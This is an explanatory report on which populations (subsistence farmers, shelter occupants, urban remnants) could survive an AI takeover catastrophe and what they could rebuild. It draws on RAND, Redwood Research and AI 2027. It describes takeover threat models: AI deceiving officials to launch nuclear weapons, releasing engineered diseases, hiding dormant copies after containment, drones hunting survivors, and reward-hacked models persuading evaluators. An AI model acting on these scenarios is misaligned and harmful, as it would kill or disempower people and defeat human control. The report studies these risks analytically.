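# Which human populations would survive an AI catastrophe, and what they could rebuild

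## What surviving and recovering mean

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems outside human control kill a large share of humanity or destroy the systems that keep people alive. Such an event could kill most people and leave some alive, though discussion tends to focus on whether everyone would die. The survivors might be farmers in a remote valley, the occupants of a bunker, or people scattered in and around depopulated cities. Who survived would depend largely on how the AI acted. The survivors' numbers, skills and location would then limit what they could rebuild.

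Researchers have paid little attention to survival and recovery. Maher and Baum (2013), in *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe*, noted that work on global catastrophes of every kind had concentrated on prevention and neglected the survivors. Much of the later work is about nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts, so applying it to AI takes some care.

### Misaligned AI and loss of control

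An AI system is misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society at large intend. This is roughly the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers. Misalignment requires neither malice nor consciousness. Developers can cause it by rewarding an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make their answers more accurate. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

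Loss of control means that people cannot switch off an AI system, or can do so only by accepting enormous losses. People might lose control gradually by handing over more and more decisions, or AI systems might actively undermine the controls on them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control. Definitions differ on whether people could ever regain control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that the European Union's code of practice leaves this open, while several other definitions imply that there is no clear way to regain it. The difference matters to survivors because they could rebuild much more easily if somebody eventually stopped the AI.

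Experts also disagree about how likely any of this is. Some consider loss of control implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction. The rest of this report is about the aftermath, assuming a catastrophe happens.

### Extinction, collapse and recovery

Extinction means the death of every human, whether all at once or because the survivors later die out. An event that kills eight billion people and leaves a thousand is not extinction, though it may lead to it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who can no longer reproduce are not yet extinct. Concluding that they will die out requires assumptions about biology and the remaining technology. Whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed is disputed, and a RAND Corporation scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would not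 be easy.

Extinction may come long after a catastrophe, so any claim about it needs a time limit, and writers choose very different ones. Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, asks whether a collapse would cause extinction within about a generation. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, allows 300 years. If the last community on Earth lasted a century and then starved, Rodriguez would count that as survival and Redwood Research as extinction, so their percentages cannot be compared directly.

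Collapse means the loss of industry, large states and long-distance trade across the world, with some people still alive. Under Rodriguez's definition, the most exact of several in the literature, nearly all of the world's critical systems (industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications, government) produce little or nothing, all at the same time, for more than six months. The EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse* page defines it as a drastic worldwide fall either in population or in political, economic or social complexity. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo (2024) object to definitions based on complexity, which are common among researchers, because they leave it unclear what is bad about a collapse. The objection has some force here, because a village that grows its own food and seldom sees an official might go on working much as before if the world's governments ended, while a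 city dweller in the same month would have no water.

Neither collapse nor extinction implies the other. People can outlive their institutions, and a fast enough killing could end the species without a collapse first. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on this distinction because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. Showing that an AI could bring down the power grid everywhere, for example, does not show how it would reach people who never had electricity.

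Recovery means the return of a stated level of technology and organisation, such as farming, metalworking or industry. Without a level the word says almost nothing. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, distinguish survivors who have neither agriculture nor industry from survivors who have agriculture alone, and they treat the return of each separately. For agriculture they divide the possibilities into three:

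- the survivors never lose it;
- they lose it and later redevelop it;
- they lose it and die out without getting it back.

The three probabilities add up to one. The same list for industry would have quite different numbers, because farming began independently in several parts of the world, while industrialisation arguably began once, in Britain, and spread from there. So humanity's recovery could be very likely if recovery means farming again, but unlikely if it means industrialising again.

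What a population must recover depends on its starting point as much as on the target. Farmers who keep their fields, seed and animals do not need to recover farming, but if they have always bought their ploughshares and knives, they may have to recover metalworking from nothing. Recovery at any level need not bring back today's institutions. Sienicki and Sienicki ask only that assessors state in advance which functions count and how much restoration is enough. They also caution that failure to recover by some date does not prove that a loss is permanent. Three hundred years without a steam engine would be a long delay, but anyone who calls the collapse irreversible still has to explain why no later generation could build one.

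### The condition: the AI no longer prevents recovery

All of this assumes that the AI has stopped, has left, or tolerates the people who remain. Otherwise, they may not survive for long, whatever they can do. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, considered whether a stocked and staffed shelter would make a difference in each proposed catastrophe. He classed runaway AI, along with alien invasion, as "overkill" because a hostile force that powerful would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors.

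An AI need not be hostile to wipe people out. Redwood Research argues that if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. The AIs might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and material. ("Motive" here means only what the system's choices favour.) Neither farming skills nor a well-supplied bunker would save anyone. But a very slight motive to spare people might be enough, because doing so would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Redwood Research presents these as low-effort, very speculative notes, and they deserve no more weight than that as a forecast. Even if the figures are wrong, people would survive only where the AI could not remove them or did not.

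Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, writes that an AI operating at global scale would need data centres, networks, power, production and robots. An AI that wrecked human industry before it could run these itself might not outlast the damage. People might also stop it deliberately, but Gruetzemacher's most drastic measures shut down power and production and accept catastrophic side effects, so they could add to the survivors' hardship. He holds that recovery cannot begin until the AI can no longer operate freely. He also warns that a contained AI could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start up again once containment relaxes. If so, a community that got old computers running a generation later would risk restarting it.

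An AI that left Earth would no longer be a danger, provided the planet was still habitable. Survivors would be less secure if the AI stayed and tolerated them. Redwood Research points out that an AI with only a slight motive to keep humans alive might still destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter, where they would survive but rebuild nothing. In a less extreme case, an AI might tolerate villages but not power stations, so farming could return but industry could not, however capable the villagers were. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the permanent loss of human influence over the future as a separate disaster from extinction or collapse, and a tolerated population could suffer that loss even if it were well fed.

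### Three kinds of survivor

Most people today get their food and water through systems that other people run. Baum and colleagues expect that if those systems fail, the survivors could be mainly people who already provide for themselves and people who prepared.

A subsistence community is a group that produces most of its own food and tools and buys little from outside. Its members may farm, herd, fish or forage. They are often among the world's poorest people, but Baum and colleagues remark that they may be among the best off after a collapse.

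People in prepared shelters rely on stores, equipment and walls instead of that independence. They include staff in government bunkers, private citizens who have bought places underground, and the occupants of any site built for the purpose. Such a site is a refuge, meaning any place, prepared or natural, where people could outlast a global catastrophe and from which they could start again. Beckstead uses "refuge" more narrowly, for places designed for this purpose, but he also counts isolated peoples among those especially likely to survive a catastrophe. The categories overlap, since a remote island village is a subsistence community living in a natural refuge.

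Urban remnants are people from cities and towns who survived by chance, immunity or improvisation, without having prepared. They would have the contents of shops, warehouses and libraries around them, but few would have ever grown a crop before the catastrophe.

Later calculations use three example populations. These are illustrations rather than predictions, and the numbers are round to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

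| Example | Kind of survivor | Number | Location | Skills at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Subsistence community | 5,000 | One valley | Farming with simple tools |
| B | People in a prepared shelter | 150 | One site | Technical training, in many cases |
| C | Urban remnants | 75,000 | All over Europe | Those of a random sample of Europeans |

Population C is about 0.01% of Europe's people. The same share survives worldwide in the most severe case Rodriguez examines, where 99.99% of humanity dies and 800,000 people remain. "At random" means that every European had the same chance of surviving. A city of a million would then have about a hundred survivors, a town of ten thousand would have about one, and a village of five hundred would have a one-in-twenty chance of having any. Europe covers roughly ten million square kilometres, so there would be on average one survivor per 130 square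 kilometres or so.

Baum and colleagues argue that whether a population can continue depends on how many survivors live near enough to one another to have children together, not on the total number of survivors. All 5,000 people in A meet that test on the first day, and so do the 150 in B, if their ages and sexes allow it. C has fifteen times as many people as A, but a survivor in C may at first know of no one else alive. Whether C's 75,000 survivors become one population or remain isolated individuals depends on how quickly they find each other.

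### What the evidence consists of

No AI catastrophe of this kind has happened, nor has industrial society collapsed worldwide from any other cause. No university has a department for the subject, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. The existing work consists of models, historical analogies and judgements by a fairly small number of people.

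In one calculation, Rodriguez takes eight million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000 and assumes, very pessimistically, that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people were in 80 groups of 100,000, each still with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 45%. The first figure is so much lower only because there are more independent groups. Rodriguez warns that the calculation understates the danger if the groups' fates are linked. Droughts and local epidemics in distant places are only weakly linked, but an AI hunting for survivors would link the fates of all the groups, since whatever helped it find one would help it find the next. The calculation therefore applies only if the condition above already holds, and the same is true of nearly everything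 borrowed from studies of nuclear war or asteroids.

Larger simulations depend on their inputs in a similar way. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates civilisations over a thousand years and uses a single setting for how far resources recover after a collapse. One modelled civilisation collapses and recovers three times when this setting is 15% or below, but only once when it is 60%. Nobody knows the correct value for Earth, and the study's starting value is close to the boundary between two such cycles and three.

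Rodriguez cites a real case, the Franklin Expedition, in which more than a hundred fit, well-supplied explorers were stranded in the Arctic and slowly died in a region where Inuit communities were living well. This is a strong warning against expecting population C to learn survival skills as it goes. It is much less relevant to population A, whose members would be at home. The rest of the world carried on during the expedition, as it has in every historical disaster, with its seed, tools and teachers intact.

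The rest is judgement, and its quality varies. Rodriguez reports that the section on surviving the first years without food, water and power systems is based on five to ten hours of work with popular books, newspaper opinion pieces and expert interviews. Baum and colleagues find it persuasive that humanity would be hard to wipe out without some decisive blow, but they concede that an unprecedented catastrophe is difficult to assess.

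## How the AI's actions decide who is left alive

Writers disagree about whether an AI catastrophe would leave any survivors. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would kill every human. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded the same year that an AI would find it very hard to kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover, thinks about a quarter of successful takeovers would lead to human extinction. In September 2026, AI researchers publicly acknowledged some chance that AI would kill off humanity within a decade, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

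These positions conflict less than they seem to. RAND asked whether an AI could kill everyone by three known means. Yudkowsky, Soares and Greenblatt are mostly concerned with what an AI would do after taking over, when nobody could stop it.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

The RAND team tried to disprove its own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, but not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described the results in Scientific American.

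The team judged that nuclear war would not kill everyone, because the nine nuclear-armed countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them, too few to hit everyone directly or to irradiate all the world's farmland. It considered disease a plausible threat. A single illness would probably leave survivors, but a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would have difficulty reaching people who had cut themselves off. Warming from carbon dioxide alone would leave habitable places near the poles, while much more potent industrial gases might leave none. The full report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, accepts this kind of heating as a true extinction threat but finds it unclear what an AI would contribute, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes it at length.

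The team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it met four requirements:

- it had extinction as an objective;
- it controlled the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories;
- it could persuade people to help and hide its actions for long enough;
- it could keep running without human maintainers.

The last requirement matters most to survivors. In passages quoted by The Sociable, the RAND paper argues that if enough people died, the infrastructure on which AI now depends would almost certainly shut down. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, likewise warns that an AI that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself. An AI that attacked too early might therefore kill billions of people and then stop working, leaving any survivors free of it.

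In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory replied that RAND had set the wrong threshold, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in 8,000. Once an AI had control, the Observatory argues, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear war, disease and climate change.

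Time does matter, since a village that can keep out a disease for two years may not be able to keep out an AI for two centuries. But nearly all of those nine million Dutch people were still alive after the surrender, so the example shows only that a takeover could happen with few deaths. Whether extinction came later would depend on what the AI did with the people it had defeated, and RAND deliberately left motives out of its analysis.

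### Would it spare anyone?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. If both claims are true, the AI need not be hostile to kill people. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people tend to die as a side effect when such an AI uses the world's resources for its own ends. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts the book's extinction story, in which the AI releases an engineered disease. In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the story is a prediction, because they consider the outcome easier to foresee than the route. RAND's objections to particular routes are therefore largely irrelevant to them, and their argument depends heavily on the claim that the AI would not care about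 people.

Greenblatt agrees that an all-powerful AI with no motive to keep people alive would end up killing them, but disagrees about how likely it is to have no such motive. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky imagines an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would reduce the AI's energy by about 4.5 ten-billionths. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault does not send people $77 because they ask. Greenblatt's estimate is about as small, but he concludes from it that even a very weak motive might be enough for an AI to spare people.

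He sees two possible sources for a motive to spare people. Training might leave the AI with a slight preference for human survival, or others might reward it for sparing people. These others could be aliens the AI later met, or distant civilisations it could never contact but whose choices it could predict and bargain over (philosophers call this acausal trade). In Redwood Research's notes, he guesses that there is an 85% chance the AI would have at least a small motive and, if it did, a 20% chance that the motive would fail in practice, for instance because rival AIs were racing and any that slowed down would fall behind. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that people survive the AI's industrial expansion on this account.

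Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in the book's online answer *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that caring in the right way is a narrow target. If an AI slightly favoured preserving people, its many other preferences would distort the result. People who value nature might still remove its parasites if they could, and an AI might similarly alter people. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes objected that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that he meant a motive strong enough to make the AI give up a billionth of its resources. He added that people have such motives, since even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

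Neither side can settle this by observation, because it concerns the structure of preferences in a machine that does not exist. Another reader shared much of Greenblatt's reasoning and still could not put the chance of even slight caring above 10 to 15%. With 85% and 15% both coming out of much the same argument, the figures are best read as a record of what Greenblatt believes:

| Cause of death, given a takeover | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
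|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| An active motive to kill people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |

He rounds the total chance of extinction to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25% to the average death toll and brings it to about half of humanity. He later became somewhat more pessimistic and raised his estimate of the chance of mass death through industrial expansion from 25% to perhaps 35%.

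An average of one half could easily mislead, because it combines outcomes in which everyone dies with others in which hardly anyone does. Outcomes in which most people die but some survive are less likely. Subtracting extinction from mass death in the first row leaves a 10% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people but not all of them. The second row adds at most another 4 percentage points. Greenblatt does not separate extinction from other mass death for the takeover itself, but he thinks the takeover could kill almost no one or a majority.

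All of these percentages also assume that the takeover succeeds, leaving survivors under an AI that holds effectively all the power on Earth and able to rebuild only as much as it allows. People could rebuild more freely after an attempt that killed billions and then failed, whether because the AI's power supply collapsed or because someone stopped it. Greenblatt mentions that failed attempts could kill many people, but gives no figure for a world in which every attempt fails. Nobody seems to have estimated the chance of a failed attempt that kills billions, although that is the catastrophe that would matter most for recovery.

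### Disease and nuclear war

The people most likely to survive a pandemic are those it never reaches. If a disease that kills 99.99% of those infected spreads through the valley of 5,000 subsistence farmers described earlier, there is about a 60% chance that nobody there survives. If it stays out, all 5,000 live, as many as would survive among fifty million infected people. The figure of 75,000 survivors in Europe's urban remnants, who live through immunity or luck, assumes this same lethality and is very sensitive to it. A disease that killed everyone it infected would leave no urban survivors except people it had missed, while the untouched valley would be no worse off.

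Whether a community is already isolated or isolates itself only in response to a pandemic could decide whether it survives. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that communities facing a species-ending pandemic would inevitably isolate themselves, but they would first need to know about it. If the disease spread widely before anyone fell ill, the 150 people in the shelter might bring it in with them, and closing the door would not protect them. A shelter with a permanent crew or a valley that rarely had visitors would be safer. However, remote communities have a mixed record in real epidemics, and few of them are entirely closed.

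A nuclear war would leave far more people alive. In the discussion below Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt guesses that a large exchange would directly kill fewer than a billion people and that the total would probably stay below a quarter of humanity. If so, about six billion people would remain, most of them used to buying their food. Survival would depend first on distance from the targets and then on food, because soot could block sunlight and cool the weather for years. People in a stocked shelter would do well as long as their stores lasted, as would people in the valley if their crops could still ripen. Because warheads fall on cities and bases, the urban survivors would no longer be a random sample, and most would come from small towns and uninvolved countries.

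An AI might start a nuclear war by deceiving officials or gaining access to the weapons. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that RAND considered both serious risks, even though it ruled out extinction. One of Greenblatt's commenters suggested that a nuclear war might be an AI's quickest way to take over if it already had enough robots, power and factories to rebuild, especially if it feared that another AI would move first.

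Combining attacks would remove some of these protections. The RAND report, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, observes that a disease would not have to kill more than 99% of people if someone also launched nuclear weapons at the population centres that survived it. A group of urban survivors large enough to start farming together would also be large enough to target. The report also warns that a much smaller humanity would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so survivors of the attack might still die out later.

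### Cutting off supplies

RAND did not examine the loss of power, water and transport as a separate method of attack. An AI could cause this loss unintentionally by killing the people who run the networks, or deliberately once it had its own electricity. People might also shut the networks down themselves to stop the AI, one of the drastic measures Gruetzemacher considers.

The effect on the three groups would be much the same whoever caused it. Farmers who draw water from a stream and plough with oxen would notice the lack of news before the lack of electricity. Over the following years they would miss bought tools, salt and medicine. People in a shelter could rely on generators and stored food until the fuel and food ran out. City dwellers would have the least time before supplies ran out. Those who survived would tend to be people near clean water and farmland, or people with a large stock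 of food, so towns would probably keep a larger share of their inhabitants than big cities.

This makes a shutdown very different from a pandemic, even if both eventually kill the same number of people. A pandemic leaves a few survivors with full warehouses, whereas after a shutdown a great many hungry people empty the warehouses, and some of them then walk into the countryside. The farmers' independence would keep them alive in the first month, but by the third the valley might no longer be isolated, and its 5,000 inhabitants could be outnumbered by people who wanted to take their seed grain.

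### Displacing people from the economy

An AI catastrophe might also happen slowly, through what some researchers call gradual disempowerment. If AI systems did more and more of the work, employers would pay less in wages, and governments that no longer depended on workers' taxes would have less reason to listen to workers. People with little income would then compete with AI-run companies for land, energy and food. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay on the same dispute about motives, compares this to what happened to horses, which lost their economic use and are now kept because some people enjoy having them.

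Owning land and growing food on it would be the best protection as long as someone enforced the owner's title. This would favour subsistence communities at first, but many of them have no secure legal right to the land they farm, and a company that wanted it could often take it legally. A shelter would be almost useless, because its owners would have no clear signal to go inside and no food store would last through a process that took decades. City dwellers would depend on payments from whoever controlled production. They might live well while the payments continued, but they would have no other support if the payments stopped.

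This route might therefore leave a large, dependent population instead of scattered survivors. It counts as an AI catastrophe here only if the systems that keep people alive stop serving them.

### Taking land and energy

Remoteness protects people much less if the AI uses their land for its own industry. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* compares a superintelligence in control of the world to a technological civilisation whose industry doubles far faster than ours. Blast radius limits the damage from a bomb and antibodies limit a disease, but this kind of industrial growth would stop only when it ran short of matter and energy. Well before then, it could cover the Earth's surface with data centres and power plants or scorch it with waste heat.

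*AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story, suggests the order in which an AI might take over land. In its "race" ending, which Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) quotes, an AI called Consensus-1 expands around people for about three months and covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. These places have a lot of open space and few inhabitants. A herding community on a grassland might be among the first to lose its home, although its isolation would have saved it from a pandemic. Farmers in a steep, cloudy mountain valley might hold out longer, since their land would be less useful to the AI. The fate of cities is hard to predict because they are crowded and built over, but already have ports, roads and power lines.

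If an AI kept expanding its industry, location and shelter would only affect who died first. Underground shelters might delay the effects of heat, and high latitudes would stay cool the longest, but the expansion would reach both. People would survive only if the AI stopped partway or had a motive to make room for them.

### Hunting survivors down

In the "race" ending, Consensus-1 finds the remaining people too much of an impediment by mid-2030. It releases engineered diseases that spread unnoticed through the major cities and infect almost everyone, and most people die within hours of the diseases taking effect. Drones then hunt down and kill the survivors, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

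These people have food, walls and training, which would help against disease, war or the loss of supplies for as long as the stores lasted, but not against a machine searching for them. A shelter stays in one place, has an entrance and gives off heat. The people who built and supplied it may also have left records, such as invoices, that would make it easy for the drones in *AI 2027* to find. The quoted passage does not mention remote farmers, so the scenario is poor evidence on whether they would be harder to find.

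The way survivors are grouped affects whether any of them escape. Suppose each place where survivors live has an independent 1% chance of escaping the drones. The shelter and the valley are each a single place, so each has a 1% chance of surviving. If the 75,000 urban survivors all live alone, about 750 of them would escape. That would leave one person for about every 13,000 square kilometres of Europe, an area about the size of Montenegro, and most survivors would never meet anyone. Scattering would save some individuals, but the population would probably still die out. The independence assumption is also generous, because a detector that could find one campfire would presumably find the others.

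Buterin disputes that the earlier steps would go so smoothly. Only one side in the story has AI superpowers, and he asks what would happen if both sides had them. He considers the biological attack "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes. If defenders could detect and resist the disease, many more people would survive, and they would be better equipped to face the drones. This is a fair criticism of the story as a forecast, but it does not help the people for whom pursuit would matter, whose defences have already failed.

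In the discussion at Redwood Research, Greenblatt also objects that by the time Consensus-1 kills everyone, it hardly needs to. The deaths make almost no difference to its chances of taking over, and killing people earlier would only have provoked a stronger response. He suggests asking how much killing more people would improve an AI's odds, for example 90% rather than 30%. Other commenters thought he underestimated the danger. They argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to fear missiles, sabotage or a competing AI, and that unlike a coup leader, it would have no use for subjects. Greenblatt accepts that weaker AIs would probably kill a larger fraction of people, but he finds human coups surprisingly bloodless and thinks this partly carries over to AI takeovers.

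An AI that killed people to protect itself would have reason to stop once the survivors could no longer threaten it.

### Would it remove those best able to rebuild?

The people most dangerous to an AI would be those with technical skill and organisation, and they are also the people who could restore industry. If an AI killed its possible rivals, the survivors would therefore be the people least able to rebuild.

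Several writers supply parts of this argument. *But why would the AI kill us?* mentions the risk that people might create other AIs, and includes the question "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, from AISafety.info, comes closest to the full argument. It allows that an AI might ignore remote populations because they would pose no threat, at least until they began to rebuild civilisation. But it addresses whether anyone would survive, so the further claim that the killing would select against useful skills is an inference, and a weaker one than it seems.

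The skills that would make someone a threat to the AI overlap only partly with the skills survivors would need. An AI that feared a competing AI would look for chip engineers, programmers, military officers and the people who run data centres. Survivors trying to feed themselves would have more use for farmers, nurses, well-diggers and smiths. If one in fifty of the 75,000 urban survivors counted as a possible rival and the AI found them all, it would kill 1,500 people and leave 73,500. The loss might be very serious for anyone hoping to make electronics again, but it would barely affect the return of farming.

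Who survives also depends on the weapon the AI uses. An AI that killed most people with a pandemic would leave skills distributed much as they were before, apart from differences between isolated and connected places. To select survivors by skill, it would then have to identify and target particular people. An AI able to do that worldwide would probably be strong enough to have few rivals left to fear, while a weaker AI with good reason to fear rivals might not be able to do it.

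An AI might even prefer to keep skilled people alive. RAND lists the ability to run without human maintainers among the things an AI would need, and an AI that lacked it would depend on electricians, power-station operators and chip-factory staff. Greenblatt notes that sparing people could help an AI keep human allies for some transitional period. Those allies would presumably include many engineers. If the AI then failed, an unusually high share of the survivors might know how to keep a power grid running.

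The argument is much stronger when applied to groups and to what they do later. A shelter with technically trained occupants, its own electricity and a radio would look more like a threat than a village of the same size, whatever the individual skills in each. And an AI that ignored the village might come back when the villagers' descendants built a generator. The survivors would then be limited in how far they could use their skills, rather than selected for lacking them, and they could discover the limit only by crossing it.

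### Keeping some people alive

An AI might also preserve people on purpose, in which case different traits would protect them. Greenblatt argues that a very slight motive could be enough to save people from industrial expansion but would not prevent many deaths during the takeover, when killing might give the AI some advantage. So people would first have to survive the takeover, through isolation or luck or because the AI had no need to kill them, before its motive to spare them took effect.

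At that point, it would help to be easy to find. Greenblatt imagines the AI expanding at full speed until it can build shelters, pausing while it collects people, and then resuming. Keeping the Earth habitable would delay it longer than this short pause, though by less than three years and probably less than one. An AI with only a weak motive to keep people alive might choose the shorter delay and collect only those it could reach quickly. If the cities were still full, their inhabitants would be the easiest to gather. After a pandemic, the easiest might be the 5,000 people in the valley, who live in one place and whose fields are visible from the air. The AI could miss people in a hidden bunker or a person living alone in a ruined suburb, and they would die if it then boiled the oceans. Greenblatt does not discuss whom the AI would collect, so this ranking is an inference from the delays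 he estimates.

Opinions differ on what life would be like for people an AI kept alive. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI that decided to keep humanity could look after it as well as is physically possible with whatever resources it set aside. In the online answers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares list ways it might go badly. The AI might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or copy their brains into a simulation and leave them to whoever seized control of it. They call these examples, not predictions, and expect that an AI would probably keep nobody. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes suspected that alien trading partners might pay for something like a pleasant zoo.

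In all these versions, people get their food, shelter and tools from the AI. Their skills would make little difference to their survival, and they could rebuild industry only if the AI allowed it. If the AI kept them comfortable for several generations and then stopped, they could have lost the skills needed to live without it.

### Ways of acting compared

The table assumes that the AI acts in one way at a time. In a combined attack, people would need the protection listed in every relevant row. People in a shelter might survive disease and war, for example, but drones could still find them. RAND identifies isolation as the main obstacle to a pandemic, drones kill people in shelters in *AI 2027*, and AISafety.info suggests that remote groups might escape attention because they pose no threat. The other entries are inferences from how each group gets its food, where it lives and how easily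 an AI could find it.

| What the AI does | What protects people | Subsistence communities | People in shelters | Urban remnants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a pandemic | Isolation; sometimes immunity | Very good if the disease stays out | Good if they seal the shelter in time | A few survive by immunity or chance |
| Starts a nuclear war | Distance from targets; stored food | Good where crops still ripen | Good while food lasts | Many, mostly from outside the targeted cities |
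| Shuts down power and supplies | Independence from the grid; stored food | Best placed, unless hungry outsiders arrive | Good at first | Poor, especially in large cities |
| Displaces people from the economy | Own land and food | Good while they keep the land | No advantage | Dependent on continued payments |
| Takes land and energy | Living where the AI has no use for the ground | Poor on open plains, better in mountains | A delay at most | Uncertain |
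| Pursues survivors | Being hard to find; posing no threat | Good only if the AI ignores harmless groups | Poor | A few escape, too far apart to meet |
| Preserves some people | Being easy to find and collect | Good, as large groups in one place | Poor if the shelter is well hidden | Poor once people have scattered |

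## Remote subsistence communities

Remote farmers and foragers have a good chance of surviving an AI catastrophe if it never reaches them and they can live without goods from outside. Many communities meet one of these conditions, but few meet both, and those that come closest are very small.

### Who they are and how many

Uncontacted peoples are Indigenous groups that avoid outsiders and have no permanent relationship with them. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a report by Survival International, which campaigns for their rights, counts at least 196 such peoples and groups in ten countries. The Amazon has 187, including 124 in Brazil, and the others live in the dry forests of Paraguay, on Indian islands, in Indonesia and in West Papua. In 2000 the organisation estimated that there were at least 70. The number has risen because the evidence has improved, as governments and Indigenous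 neighbours monitor the forests more closely and loggers and miners push further into them.

The total of 196 mixes two ways of counting. Brazil counts each group separately, even when several probably belong to the same people, while the figures for other countries treat related groups as one. The Mashco Piro of Peru therefore count once, although they live in separate groups across an area nearly half the size of Costa Rica. Counting every group separately would give a higher total.

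The total population is much less certain than the number of groups, but it cannot be large. The largest group, the Mashco Piro, has about 750 people, and some groups have only a handful. If all 196 were as large as the Mashco Piro, they would total 147,000 people, or less than 0.002% of humanity. About 95% of uncontacted groups live in the Amazon, so a severe drought there, or an AI that took over the land, could affect most of them at once. Their fates are therefore not independent, although Rodriguez's calculation requires them to be.

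Most people in subsistence communities have contact with outsiders. Some foragers trade regularly with their neighbours, and herders commonly sell animals and buy grain. Smallholders, who farm small plots largely with their own family's labour, far outnumber foragers and herders. The world has roughly 600 million farms, about five in six of them smaller than two hectares. At four people per household, those small farms would be home to about two billion people.

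### What they get from outside

A small farm may still depend on outside goods. Even most uncontacted peoples have metal tools, according to Survival International. They got them by trading with other tribes, taking them from nearby settlements, or finding them abandoned or washed ashore. Farmers who go to market every week probably depend on outside goods much more.

The harm from losing outside supplies would depend on how quickly each one ran out. Many smallholders buy part of their food, often with wages or money from relatives in town, and they would feel the loss within weeks. Farmers who use fertiliser would see lower yields at the next harvest, as would those who plant hybrid maize, because seed saved from hybrids yields less. Diesel pumps and mills would stop when the fuel ran out. Vaccinated adults would stay immune to measles, but children born later would go unvaccinated.

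If bought fertiliser accounts for a third of the harvest in the valley of 5,000 people, the same fields would feed only about 3,300 without it, and the villagers would have one season to find another way to feed the rest. If the valley instead uses no fertiliser, but each of its 1,000 households wears out a hoe every five years, the villagers would need 200 new blades a year. That is also a serious problem, but they would have several years to work on it and could start with scrap.

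Few of the two billion smallholders could live without buying anything. If one in a hundred could, that would be 20 million people, over a hundred times the upper limit for uncontacted peoples. One in a hundred is only an example, and the real share would depend partly on how long they had to go without trade, because far more communities could get through a year than a generation.

A community that doesn't rely on trade can still lose its ability to feed itself. Outlook India's *From Hunting In Forests To Seeking Food* (November 2026) reported that about 20 members of an isolated Awá community had come out of the Brazilian Amazon looking for food. *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food* (Rao, 2026) gives the destruction of their forest as the likely reason. They lived off land that other people were destroying, and an AI that took the forest for its own industry would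 do them the same harm.

### Remote places in the 1918 influenza

The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 killed 2% to 5% of the world's population and reached most remote places, so it is a good test of whether remoteness protects people from disease.

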